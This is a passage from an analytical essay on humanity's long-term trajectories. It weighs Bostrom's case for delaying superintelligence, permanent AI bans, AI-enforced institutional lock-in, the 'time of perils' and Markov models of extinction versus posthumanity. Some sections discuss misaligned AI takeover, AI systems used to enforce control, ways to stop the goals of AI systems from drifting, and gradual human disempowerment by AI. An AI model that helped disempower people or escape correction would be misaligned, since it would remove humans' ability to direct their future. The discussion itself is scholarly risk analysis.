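The limit also depends on what people could achieve without superintelligence and on how much they care about the distant future. If ordinary medicine could raise life expectancy to 700 years, the limit would be 50%. If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%, because most of those extra centuries are far away.

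Bostrom's model is a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a temporary one. When he lets the risk fall with further safety research, a delay can be worthwhile, though usually one of less than ten years. A longer wait is justified if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to build superintelligence.

Bostrom takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people alive now, and leaves future generations for later work. If future people count too, as they did for Parfit, even a long delay could be worth it for a small reduction in risk. But a permanent ban might deprive future people of much longer and better lives. Counting them therefore strengthens the case for delay more clearly than the case for a permanent ban.

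In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who credits Bostrom as one of his main influences, finds this narrow focus reckless. He notes that in some cases immediate launch comes out best in the model even with a 95% risk of catastrophe. He thinks Bostrom can't avoid responsibility for such results by saying he was only exploring one perspective, since Bostrom chose which perspective to publish first.

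Häggström also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live rather than what they want. Many people care about their grandchildren's future and the survival of humanity, and he thinks few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom also doesn't mention consent, whereas Häggström would require the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a risk.

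The point about preferences is the most damaging, because a calculation of people's interests that leaves out what they care about could favor something almost nobody wants. The demand for consent is also reasonable, but it doesn't support a permanent ban. A majority might reject superintelligence today and accept it in a century, when it was safer, and an irreversible ban would deny them that choice.

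### The best case for permanence

The strongest argument for a permanent ban is that alignment may be unsolvable. If every attempt to build superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, however long people prepared, then Bostrom's own model would favor never building it. Under a ban, people could still improve medicine and benefit from the AI they already had.

Such a ban could last forever without being perfect from the beginning. Suppose its chance of failure is 1% in the first year and then falls by 2% each year, so that it is 0.98% in the second year and about 0.13% after a century. The yearly chances add up to about one half, which gives the ban a 61% chance of lasting forever. In principle, a cycle of collapse and recovery could also continue forever if its yearly chance of ending fell fast enough.

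The yearly risk of the ban failing might fall for a while if governments dismantled the most advanced chip factories, the skills needed to run them died out, or building superintelligence became as shameful as using poison gas. But for the ban to be permanent, the risk would have to keep falling indefinitely. If it stopped at 0.01% a year, the ban would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years. Human institutions have never improved steadily for anything like that long. Davidson suggests that aligned AI might enforce a ban indefinitely, but people would first have to build AI they could trust to do this, which may require much of the research they were trying to ban.

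## Judging whether a posthuman condition would last

If a ban on advanced AI eventually failed, humanity might become posthuman, but it wouldn't necessarily stay that way. Bostrom points out that a posthuman civilization could return to a human condition or die out, whereas extinction is permanent. So the chance that humanity has *ever* been posthuman can only rise over time, but the chance that it is posthuman at a given date can rise or fall.

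A fall from posthumanity would take different forms depending on what had made people posthuman. If medicine had let them live for a thousand years, a war could destroy that medicine, and their children would have ordinary lifespans. Uploaded people would have no biological bodies to return to, so if their computers stopped for good and no biological humans were left, humanity would be extinct.

A fall might also be temporary. Suppose that a posthuman civilization collapses once every 100,000 years on average and takes 1,000 years to recover. It would be posthuman 99% of the time. But if each collapse had even a small fixed chance of ending in extinction, the civilization would eventually go extinct.

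### Reasons to expect the risk to shrink

Bostrom suggests three reasons why a civilization that got through the next few centuries might then be very safe. Superintelligent planning could guide it. Self-sustaining settlements around many stars would make it hard for one disaster to reach everyone. And once people had developed all the revolutionary technologies, any that were bound to destroy civilization would already have done so. He thinks similar reasons apply to the risk of reverting from a posthuman condition.

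The last reason is weak on its own because it covers only the danger of inventing a terrible weapon, not the yearly risk of living with it afterwards. Superintelligent planning might prevent anyone from ever using such a weapon, but people's safety would then depend on the planning.

### How an institution could keep its goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how an institution could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. It assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, though the AI doesn't have to be superintelligent.

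The institution first needs a reliable record of its goals. Computers can store several copies and use the majority version when they disagree. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong after a year. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 3,400, and with eleven it is about 1 in 2 billion. Repairing damaged copies each year keeps errors from building up, and spreading the copies around the world keeps a local disaster from destroying them all.

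Written goals can be hard to apply to new situations. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have learned the goals in great detail. When a difficult case came up, an institution pursuing those goals could start a fresh copy of a stored mind and ask it.

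Other AI systems would carry out the decisions. They could do everything the institution needed to survive, including policing and defense, so it wouldn't depend on the loyalty of human officials or soldiers. But they would have to keep learning about the world, and this might gradually change their goals. The institution could often reset them to an earlier, tested state, or have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones. It could also explain a hard decision to several fresh copies in different ways and see whether they agreed. If a line of thought kept changing the systems' goals, a very cautious institution could forbid it, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

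This arrangement would also remove aging and succession as sources of change. A dictator's successor often wants something different, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI systems don't age, and better medicine might stop people from aging too. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. If that's right, replacing human soldiers and officials with loyal AI would matter much more than immortality.

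### What this assumes

The plan works only if people can align AI with the institution's goals. Finnveden and colleagues think this would require solving only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem. The AI wouldn't need to be more capable than a human, and its values would only have to be close to its makers' values. A dominant institution could also ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and expensive safety methods. The researchers expect this version of the problem to be solvable with enough time and investment, but don't claim that people will solve it before misaligned AI takes over.

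Finnveden and colleagues also assume that the institution starts with unchallenged military and economic power. It would then have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and perhaps from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption threatens people everywhere mainly by blocking sunlight for years, but AI systems could run on nuclear power. Aliens could be stronger than the institution, but the models that Finnveden and colleagues consider best suggest that nobody will meet any for billions of years.

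They argue that this kind of stability is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would bring it about. They consider the arguments about storage and defense solid, and are less sure that the AI systems' goals wouldn't drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution willing to stagnate could avoid nearly all change. The same methods could therefore also hold humanity permanently below the posthuman level.

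The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on copies. Copies protect against independent errors, but identical AI systems would share any design flaw, so even a unanimous vote among a million of them could be wrong. Finnveden and colleagues have a related worry that an attack on computer systems might do worldwide damage in a centralized world but not in a divided one.

### How small the risk would have to be

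The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the idea that humanity faces high risk now but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized it, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and later in *High risk, low reward*. He starts with people who put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 20% per century. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average.

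A million years is 10,000 centuries. The table uses the earlier formula for a constant exit chance, with the 20% figure and three lower levels that Thorstad considers for the time after the perils.

| Risk per century | Roughly per year | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 450 | 1 in 10^969 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | Less than 1 in 10^43 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
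| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 37% |

For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk can be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million. That is roughly 3,000 times lower than the pessimists' figure, and a 90% chance requires a risk about 20,000 times lower than that figure. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Thorstad uses, puts natural risk alone at 1 in 10,000 per century, the same as the bottom row. So even a civilization that eliminated every human-made danger would probably not last a million years unless it also learned to survive natural ones.

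A posthuman civilization could end by going extinct or by reverting to a human condition, so its chance of ending would be higher than its chance of extinction alone. But some existential catastrophes wouldn't end posthumanity, since a posthuman tyranny could last as long as a good society.

### Why the usual reasons may be too weak

Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented dangerous technologies. Thorstad replies that future technologies will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs to explain how people will learn to control those technologies, and he finds three popular explanations inadequate.

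One reason existential risk might fall is that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad notes that some countries already contain over 5% of the world's population. A world government would represent at most twenty times as many people as one of these countries, so reducing existential risk could be at most twenty times as important to it. This is far less than the pessimist needs. But his calculation covers only how much a government would care about the risk. A world government could also end arms races between countries, and that benefit depends little on how many people it represents.

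The second explanation comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Under some conditions, this makes the risk fall exponentially toward zero, which gives humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. If the risk stayed constant, it would have to be about 1 in 1.4 billion a year or lower for humanity to have an even chance of lasting one billion years.

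Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but doubts the model's assumptions. The model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists worry about technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Safety research can also be dangerous. For example, technology that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them toward it. The result also depends on societies spending the optimal amount on safety, which they are unlikely to do when much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

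These are good reasons not to rely on the model's prediction. The third explanation, settling space, would mainly reduce natural risk, which Ord estimates is a tiny part of a total risk of one in six this century.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilization under a single system able to manage the risks, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This argument is Bostrom's first reason, and *AGI and Lock-in* describes how such a system might work. If Thorstad is right about the other explanations of how the time of perils could end, the case for a very long posthuman future depends mostly on AI.

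Experience couldn't confirm that case for a very long time. If an AI-run civilization went 1,000 years without a failure, that record alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that its yearly risk was below about 1 in 330. Showing a yearly risk below 1 in 1.4 million this way would take more than 4 million years without a failure. People would have to judge its safety from how it works instead, and Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

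### Whether spreading through space would help

The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends settling space in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. Thorstad grants that settlements light-years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from one to another, but thinks building them would take many millennia. He doubts that, before then, a few settlers on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth.

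A reply to him, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suggests that some settlers would deliberately cut themselves off. A hostile AI can travel as a radio signal only if somebody receives it and runs it, so a settlement that refused all contact might survive. One reader objects that the AI could send a killer probe instead, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. The objection seems right within the solar system, where settlements would be fragile and their people would die if the machines that supplied their air stopped working.

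Settling other stars could increase the risk. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) argues that it would create many independent groups, any of which might start a disaster that could destroy a whole galaxy. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outward and destroy everything it reached. If 100,000 settlements each had a one in a million chance per year of causing such a disaster, the total risk would be almost 10% a year. Nobody knows whether such disasters are possible.

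Two replies to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* disagree with it. Lukas expects interstellar expansion to be slow enough that, if people have solved alignment, very capable AI would have plenty of time to find solutions first. For example, AI monitors could travel with the settlers and stop them from doing anything too dangerous. The other reply suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light could permanently reduce the risk of extinction to zero. The expansion of the universe would also have to carry the probes out of reach, since a disaster spreading at the speed of light would otherwise eventually catch them.

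Dispersal therefore protects a civilization against disasters that stay local, while central control protects it against people who could start a disaster that spreads. It could have both protections if it sent the same stable AI to every settlement, but every settlement would then share any flaw in that AI.

### Lasting capability and lasting values

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) is about whether choices made this century could shape the future for as long as civilization lasts. It focuses on values and treats the survival of a particular government as much less important. Bostrom's families of scenarios depend only on capability, so a civilization could remain posthuman however often its values changed.

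Values can also last while capability changes enormously. Forethought gives the example of the liberal values of the United States' founders, which have survived in recognizable form for about 250 years. If the country built superintelligence first and then used AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the values might last for an extremely long time.

Some mechanisms that Forethought describes would mainly preserve values. Parents or governments might design the next generation to share their beliefs, and people might alter their own minds so that they could never change their politics or religion. Other mechanisms could preserve capability even if values kept changing. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, many societies could keep their territory indefinitely, each with its own way of life. Once people had invented everything important, new inventions would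 no longer disrupt the existing order.

Forethought also explains how a short period of stability could become a very long one. A government that was secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Suppose it has a 10% chance of failing in the first period, and this chance halves each time the period doubles. It then has an 81% chance of lasting forever. A government that survived would pass a million years in its seventeenth period. If the chance of failure stayed at 10% in every period, only 17% would survive all seventeen.

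The best hope for a lasting posthuman condition is that the civilization keeps using its abilities to make itself safer, whether the thing to be protected is a government or a level of technology. A constant yearly risk would eventually bring the civilization down, so the risk would have to keep falling fast enough to give it a chance of surviving. Posthumanity could then last for an immensely long time, with or without the values of the people who created it. Unlike extinction, though, it would not be permanent, because even in the most optimistic case it would end when the universe ran out of usable energy.

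## Testing the claim that only extinction and posthumanity last

Recurrent collapse and plateau both keep humanity inside the human condition, and the longer humanity has to stay there, the more chances it has to leave. This suggests that in the very distant future only the other two families, extinction and posthumanity, will be left. The argument has five premises:

1. The human condition is a narrow band of capability.
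2. In every period there is some chance that humanity will leave it.
3. These chances don't shrink fast enough for humanity to stay forever.
4. The only ways out are extinction and posthumanity.
5. Neither is readily reversed.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that humanity will leave the human condition with probability one. Premise 4 determines which condition it enters next, and premise 5 implies that it stays there. Premise 1 only makes premise 2 more plausible, since a civilization that did not change at all could stay in even the narrowest band.

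### Who believes it

Bostrom holds a cautious version of this claim. He argues that the longer the period, the less likely civilization is to stay within the human condition throughout. This alone proves little, because it is true of any state that humanity can leave, including posthumanity. He also thinks a plateau might have "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse, since a very stable political system could preserve complete stasis. He accepts premise 5 only in part, because he thinks a posthuman civilization could revert.

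Baum and colleagues similarly expect civilization to "either die out or transform". They point out that farming and industry have already transformed it, and that a civilization like ours would be unlikely to survive a billion years of the kinds of events that caused past mass extinctions. They admit they may be underestimating how well modern civilization can avoid or absorb catastrophes, but they think it is at least as easy to overestimate this, because we are judging our civilization from inside it.

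Yudkowsky and Soares state this claim most directly, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. They say that humanity will either go extinct or somehow get through the transition to a world with smarter beings. They think one of these will "most likely" happen eventually, but concede that humanity could in theory stay where it is forever. Their claim doesn't depend on AI alone, since genetic engineering could also produce much smarter humans. Their second outcome is narrower than posthumanity, because a world where people with ordinary minds lived for a thousand years would be posthuman on Bostrom's list but wouldn't contain anything smarter than us.

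Toby Ord makes a claim in *The Precipice* (2020) that sounds similar. He thinks humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom, and that within a few centuries it will either act decisively to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its long-term potential. This is a reason to think the present level of danger can't last, but the human condition still could, because a humanity that had made itself safe might stay human for a very long time.

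Wong and Bartlett, cited by Blanco and colleagues, propose a different pair of outcomes, burnout or awakening, in which the civilization that lasts is one that has deliberately limited its growth. In the earlier study of ten scenarios, Haqq-Misra and colleagues judged that three worlds with no growth would probably be sustainable in the long term. They saw no such guarantee for a world whose posthuman machinery extended to the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. These are judgments about imagined worlds, and one of the three stable ones, Transhumanism, is itself posthuman, but they suggest that a more capable civilization isn't necessarily more durable.

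### Four states and the exits between them

The forum post *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov* explains how to calculate where such a process ends up. If a state has several exits with constant chances, and each leads to a permanent state, the probability of leaving by a given exit is that exit's chance divided by the sum of all the exits' chances.

Suppose that each year humanity has a 0.01% chance of going extinct, a 0.1% chance of becoming posthuman and a 0.01% chance of entering a locked plateau, perhaps under a world government that nobody can overthrow. The total is 0.12% a year, so on average about 830 years pass before one of the three happens. If all three are permanent, humanity has about an 8% chance of ending in extinction, 83% in posthumanity and 8% in the plateau. The claim that only extinction and posthumanity last is then false in about one history out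 of twelve. Premise 3 fails in those histories because the chance of leaving drops to zero once the plateau begins.

Removing one exit also makes the others more likely. If nobody could ever lock in a plateau, its share would be split between the other two in proportion to their existing shares, giving 9% and 91%. The forum post finds the same effect in a model based on Ord's estimates of existential risk. Nuclear war causes 0.095 percentage points of the total risk over 100 years, but eliminating it lowers the total by only 0.082 points, because another catastrophe would occur in some of the histories that nuclear war would have ended.

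Now suppose that the plateau has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of ending, which would return humanity to the ordinary human condition with its original odds. Suppose also that posthumanity has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of ending in extinction.

| Years from now | Ordinary human condition | Plateau | Posthuman | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 6% | 58% | 6% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 83% | 9% |
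| 100,000 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 80% | 17% |
| 1 million | Almost none | Almost none | 34% | 66% |
| 10 million | Almost none | Almost none | 1 in 24,000 | Nearly all |

The combined share of extinction and posthumanity rises from 92% after 10,000 years to 97% after 100,000 and almost 100% after a million, but posthumanity's own share falls over time. If posthumanity also had a 1 in 1 million chance each year of falling back to the human condition, its share after a million years would be only slightly lower, at 31% instead of 34%, because most civilizations that fell back would become posthuman again.

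The result depends heavily on which state is easier to leave. If the chance of leaving were 1 in 1 million for the plateau and 1 in 100,000 for posthumanity, after a million years humanity would be extinct in 96% of histories, on a plateau in 3% and posthuman in only 0.3%. Someone who believed those numbers should conclude that extinction lasts and that a plateau is the next most likely outcome.

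### A civilization that never settles down

Baumann (2020), in *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, models civilization as a dynamical system, meaning one whose present state determines how it changes next. The state s has three parts:

- p, the share of power that each value system holds, with all the shares adding up to 1
- c, the degree of cooperation between value systems, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for perfect compromise
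- a, the level of technology, from 0 for none to 1 for every technology that is physically possible

A function f gives the change from each state to the next:

s(t + 1) = s(t) + f(s(t))

A fixed point is a state in which f is zero, so nothing changes. A fixed point with a = 0 is extinction, and one with a = 1 is a civilization with every possible technology. At a fixed point in between, technology has stopped advancing, which is a plateau in Bostrom's sense if it stopped below the posthuman level. At each level, power can be arranged in many ways. For example, one value system might control everything, or several might share power with or without cooperating. The system can also enter a cycle, in which some or all of the three parts keep repeating. Recurrent collapse would be a cycle in technology (a), though Baumann thinks technology is less likely to cycle than values are.

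The model therefore allows all four families of outcomes, and its mathematics doesn't favor extinction and posthumanity over the other two. Baumann finds it quite plausible that civilization would get stuck at a middling level of technology if innovation were hard enough or people had too little incentive to pursue it.

Baumann also raises a more basic objection: civilization may never converge on anything. It has only one starting point, which may lie outside the basin of every attractor. He compares this with biological evolution, which has gone on for billions of years without settling into a stable mix of species or a repeating cycle.

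This challenges premise 5 only if technology keeps wandering too, because a civilization can stay posthuman however often its values change.

Suppose that technology has levels from 0 to 10, where 0 is extinction, 1 to 3 are the human condition, and 4 to 10 are posthuman. Every thousand years it moves up or down one level with equal probability, except that from level 10 it can only go down. On average, a civilization that starts at level 3 lasts 51,000 years and falls back from posthumanity to the human condition three times. It always ends in extinction, because that is the only level it can't leave. Baumann himself suggests that if civilization drifts indefinitely, a dangerous combination of values and technology may eventually arise and make extinction all but inevitable, although he considers this argument very abstract and says that the risk might fall despite the drift. So if technology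 never settles, extinction lasts but posthumanity does not.

### A plateau that gets harder to leave

A plateau could escape premise 3 if its exit chance kept falling fast enough, as it would have to for an endless cycle of collapse or a permanent ban on AI. One reason to expect some fall is Lindy's law, the observation that things that don't wear out, such as technologies, can be expected to last longer the longer they have already lasted. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, apply it to the detectable emissions of alien technology. They assume that the expected remaining lifetime is a constant k times the present age. It follows that something of age L has this chance of reaching a greater age M:

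(L/M)^(1 + 1/k)

If k is 1, a plateau that has lasted 1,000 years can expect to last another 1,000, and its chance of reaching 100,000 years is 1 in 10,000. With the same expected remaining lifetime but a constant exit chance, it would be about 1 in 10^43. A higher k raises the chance under Lindy's law, but the exponent is always greater than one, so the chance stays below 1 in 100. Lindy's law therefore makes old plateaus much more durable, but they all still end, so premise 3 still holds.

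To do better, the people in charge would have to keep making the plateau more secure. Finnveden and colleagues describe how advanced AI might let an institution do this. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might become locked in indefinitely this century, though nobody knows whether such a lock-in could be undone.

As with cycles of collapse, uncertainty about whether a plateau has any exit matters more than the exact exit chance. Suppose the plateau in the worked example is equally likely to have no exit or an exit chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. About 4% of histories would then still be on the plateau after a million years, and about 4% after a hundred million. The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that humanity will end up extinct or posthuman unless it enters a plateau with no exit. The more likely one thinks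 such a plateau is, the weaker this version is.

### The time left on Earth

Premise 3 concerns what would happen given unlimited time, but the Earth will be habitable for only another few hundred million to few billion years, according to Baum and colleagues. In principle, a plateau could last until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. To have an even chance of lasting 500 million years, its chance of ending could be no more than about 1 in 720 million a year.

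The warming Sun would eventually end even a long plateau on Earth, because people would have to leave or die. For a plateau confined to this planet, that deadline strengthens the claim that only extinction and posthumanity last. A civilization that moved elsewhere without changing much would be an exception. A few million people with ordinary lifespans in plain space habitats would meet none of Bostrom's five specific tests for a posthuman condition, though somebody might argue that the move itself was as profound a change as those the tests describe.

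The objection is much stronger over shorter periods. A plateau with a 1 in 1 million chance of ending each year has a 90% chance of lasting through Bostrom's horizon of 100,000 years. Such a plateau lasts for any practical purpose, even though it isn't permanent. The claim that only extinction and posthumanity last is therefore incomplete without a time period.

### A claim that is hard to get wrong

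Premise 4 is almost true by definition. A line that leaves the middle zone of Bostrom's graph has to go up or down. His list of posthuman features is also open-ended, so almost any radical transformation that people survive would confirm the claim. Such a transformation might not need technology. Baum and colleagues expect humanity's descendants to become a different species through genetic drift alone if they last long enough, and a large enough difference would count as posthuman.

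Many different futures would confirm the claim, so we learn little from it about any of them. Replacing "posthuman" with a single criterion makes the claim more informative but less likely to be true. Suppose that, in the first version of the worked example, 60% of the posthuman futures raise life expectancy above 500 years. The final shares would be 50% for very long lives, 33% for other posthuman futures, 8% for extinction and 8% for the plateau. The claim that humanity will either die out or reach a life expectancy above 500 years would have only a 58% chance of being true.

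The claim also leaves open how good the future will be. Forethought rejects "Dichotomy", its name for the idea that possible futures divide sharply into two kinds by their value, partly because different groups may end up controlling different shares of the future's resources. One posthuman civilization could therefore contain both wonderful and terrible societies.

### Why posthumanity might outlast a plateau

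Even a posthuman civilization would eventually run out of usable energy, so extinction is the only strictly permanent state, and premise 5 would be false without the word "readily". The two-outcome claim is a good guide only over a period long enough for a plateau to have probably ended but short enough for a posthuman civilization to have probably survived. In the worked example, half of all plateaus end within about 70,000 years and half of all posthuman civilizations last at least 690,000, so the period lies between those two times. If the two states were equally hard to leave, there would be no such period.

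Posthumanity may be harder to leave than the human condition, partly because a civilization can leave the human condition by rising or falling, while a posthuman civilization that keeps rising is still posthuman. In the worked example, a civilization in the human condition has a 0.1% chance of rising out of it each year and a 0.01% chance of going extinct, or 0.11% combined. For a posthuman civilization, only the 0.01% chance of extinction would remain, even if posthumans were no better at avoiding disasters than we are.

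Changing goals are probably also more dangerous to a plateau than to posthumanity. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, says that agents have a strong incentive to stop their goals from drifting, but that this seems very difficult in chaotic systems. He is unsure whether even a superintelligent civilization would manage it. If it can't, a plateau that depends on everyone continuing to reject certain technologies would be at risk. A posthuman civilization could change its goals many times and still want its medicine and computers, though some new goals might lead it to give up technology or start a ruinous war.

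Both reasons are weaker when a single government holds all power. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a threshold of ability above which a united, patient civilization that has no opponents and understands existential risks well could take over much of the accessible universe. Human intelligence already seems to be above that threshold. Such a civilization would be able to leave a plateau but could choose to stay, and its unity and lack of rivals would make that choice much easier to maintain. Such a plateau might last as long as a posthuman civilization.

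## Futures that fit none of the four families

Nearly any future fits on Bostrom's graph, since capability has to rise, fall, level off or fluctuate. But the graph tracks only the capability of humanity as a whole, so it doesn't show who holds power, how good life is, or whether everybody is on the same path. Some futures are therefore hard to place, and the graph leaves out the most important feature of some that are easy to place.

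Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graph unlabeled because there are many ways to measure a civilization. The choice of measure can determine whether a trajectory rises or falls. If the population doubles while the average life gets much worse, a graph of population will rise while a graph of average quality of life falls. Including animals' welfare may put even the present below zero, since people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of which had suffered on factory farms.

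### Prosperous but powerless

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. People now influence the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. A government that depends on its citizens has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

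AI could weaken this dependence one job at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, which then have to do the same. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies, and polices the country with machines, has less to fear from a strike or a revolt. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, and so influence what they want.

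These losses can reinforce one another, because companies can use their economic power to shape laws and public opinion in ways that may speed up the replacement of people. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could become effectively irreversible.

Disempowerment can be relative, in which case people lose influence compared with AI but may still live well, or absolute, in which case they may struggle to meet their basic needs. Suppose that people earn 60% of all income today, that their income grows by 2% a year, and that the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years their share of income has fallen to 1.4%, but they are 2.7 times as rich, so most of them might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

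Owning the machines might protect people who no longer work, much as pensioners now live on their investments. But governments enforce property rights, and a government that no longer needed its human citizens might stop enforcing theirs. The protection ownership gives therefore depends on whether people keep control of the state after it stops needing them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI isn't enough for permanent disempowerment. People who let AI run the power grid are not disempowered if they can replace the system or take back the job. The loss becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to restore their influence. This test is useful because it separates a society that relies heavily on AI from one that can no longer change course.

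On Bostrom's graph, a world of rich but powerless humans would probably count as posthuman, since AI would have transformed work, wealth and government. The line would be the same if people directed those machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, says they all assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose power. That assumption may be wrong. In a related scenario by Kasirzadeh, which the paper also discusses, AI gradually wears down economic and political systems and makes a collapse more likely. Such a collapse could also stop AI progress, and the long-run outcome would then depend on whether people recovered.

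### Permanent tyranny

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) puts world tyranny in two different categories. If a fundamentalist government uses surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress permanently, the result is a "crunch", in which humanity never becomes posthuman. If an intolerant government rules a posthuman world and allows only a small part of the good that world could contain, the result is a "shriek". In the scheme of four families, the first would be a plateau and the second posthumanity, even though the two governments might have the same ideology and the same secret police.

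Knowing that a future world is a dictatorship does little to show which of the four families it belongs to, because tyranny's effect on capability isn't obvious. In *Big Brother is Watching*, one of the ten scenarios of Haqq-Misra and colleagues, an autocrat rules about 30 billion people after 1,000 years, and growth continues at 0.12% a year. But the same world collapsed repeatedly in the simulation by Blanco and colleagues.

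How long the tyranny lasts matters just as much. Bostrom did not count a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

Forethought gives an example of how a tyranny could look like an improvement. Suppose a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilization lasted. The expected value of the future would be 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the tyranny, compared with 99% without the government. Someone who looked only at the odds of extinction would choose the government and make the future worse on average.

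### Two populations on different paths

Humanity might split into groups that live in very different ways. In *Out of Eden*, another scenario of Haqq-Misra and colleagues, opponents of technology have restored the Earth to a pristine state and limited their own growth, while supporters of technology have spread through the solar system. In *Deus Ex Machina*, sentient AI leaves the Earth and builds enormous structures around the Sun, leaving behind some technology that frees the remaining humans from scarcity. The total population is about 200 trillion, two hundred times Bostrom's threshold for the posthuman condition, though life on Earth could still be fairly familiar.

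If humanity splits into groups that develop differently, a single line can't describe its future. A line that follows the most advanced group would show a posthuman future, while one that follows the people on Earth might show a plateau. A line that averages the groups would describe a way of life that nobody has.

It is better to draw a line for each group, but the lines aren't independent. If the people on Earth have a 1 in 1 million chance each year of ending their plateau themselves, they have a 90% chance of keeping it for 100,000 years. If their more powerful neighbors also have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of invading or converting them, that chance falls to 33%. An unchanged population beside a posthuman one can last only as long as the posthumans let it or as long as it can defend itself.

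Bostrom described a much harsher division, in which one uploaded person repeatedly improves their own mind and becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly as they are. That person could be the only posthuman, and if they prevent others from uploading, the division is also a tyranny.

### Competition that nobody chose

Farming spread even though most people probably wouldn't have chosen it. It fed more people from the same land, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win when they fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced, yet Bostrom's graph shows farming as a step up.

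Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses this history to introduce the idea of an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This could happen if technology stopped changing, so that whatever practices won at that level of technology stayed dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the competitors want. Digital minds that copied themselves might evolve to work harder and care about little else. Space settlers who put all their resources into further expansion might crowd out those who used some to enjoy life. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete.

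Modern history seems to count against this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive, and they haven't been conquered as a result. Assadi replies that people may have the freedom to make such choices only temporarily. Incomes are far above subsistence today, but total wealth may eventually stop growing while the population continues to rise. If the average income were 20 times subsistence when that happened, population growth of 1% a year would use up the surplus in about 300 years. Technology also changes too fast now for competition to eliminate every disadvantageous custom, but that change might eventually slow.

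Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- a world government that can ban practices which give an advantage but which people don't want
- strong coordination between independent powers
- a large advantage for defenders, so that a community can ignore its rivals and live as it likes

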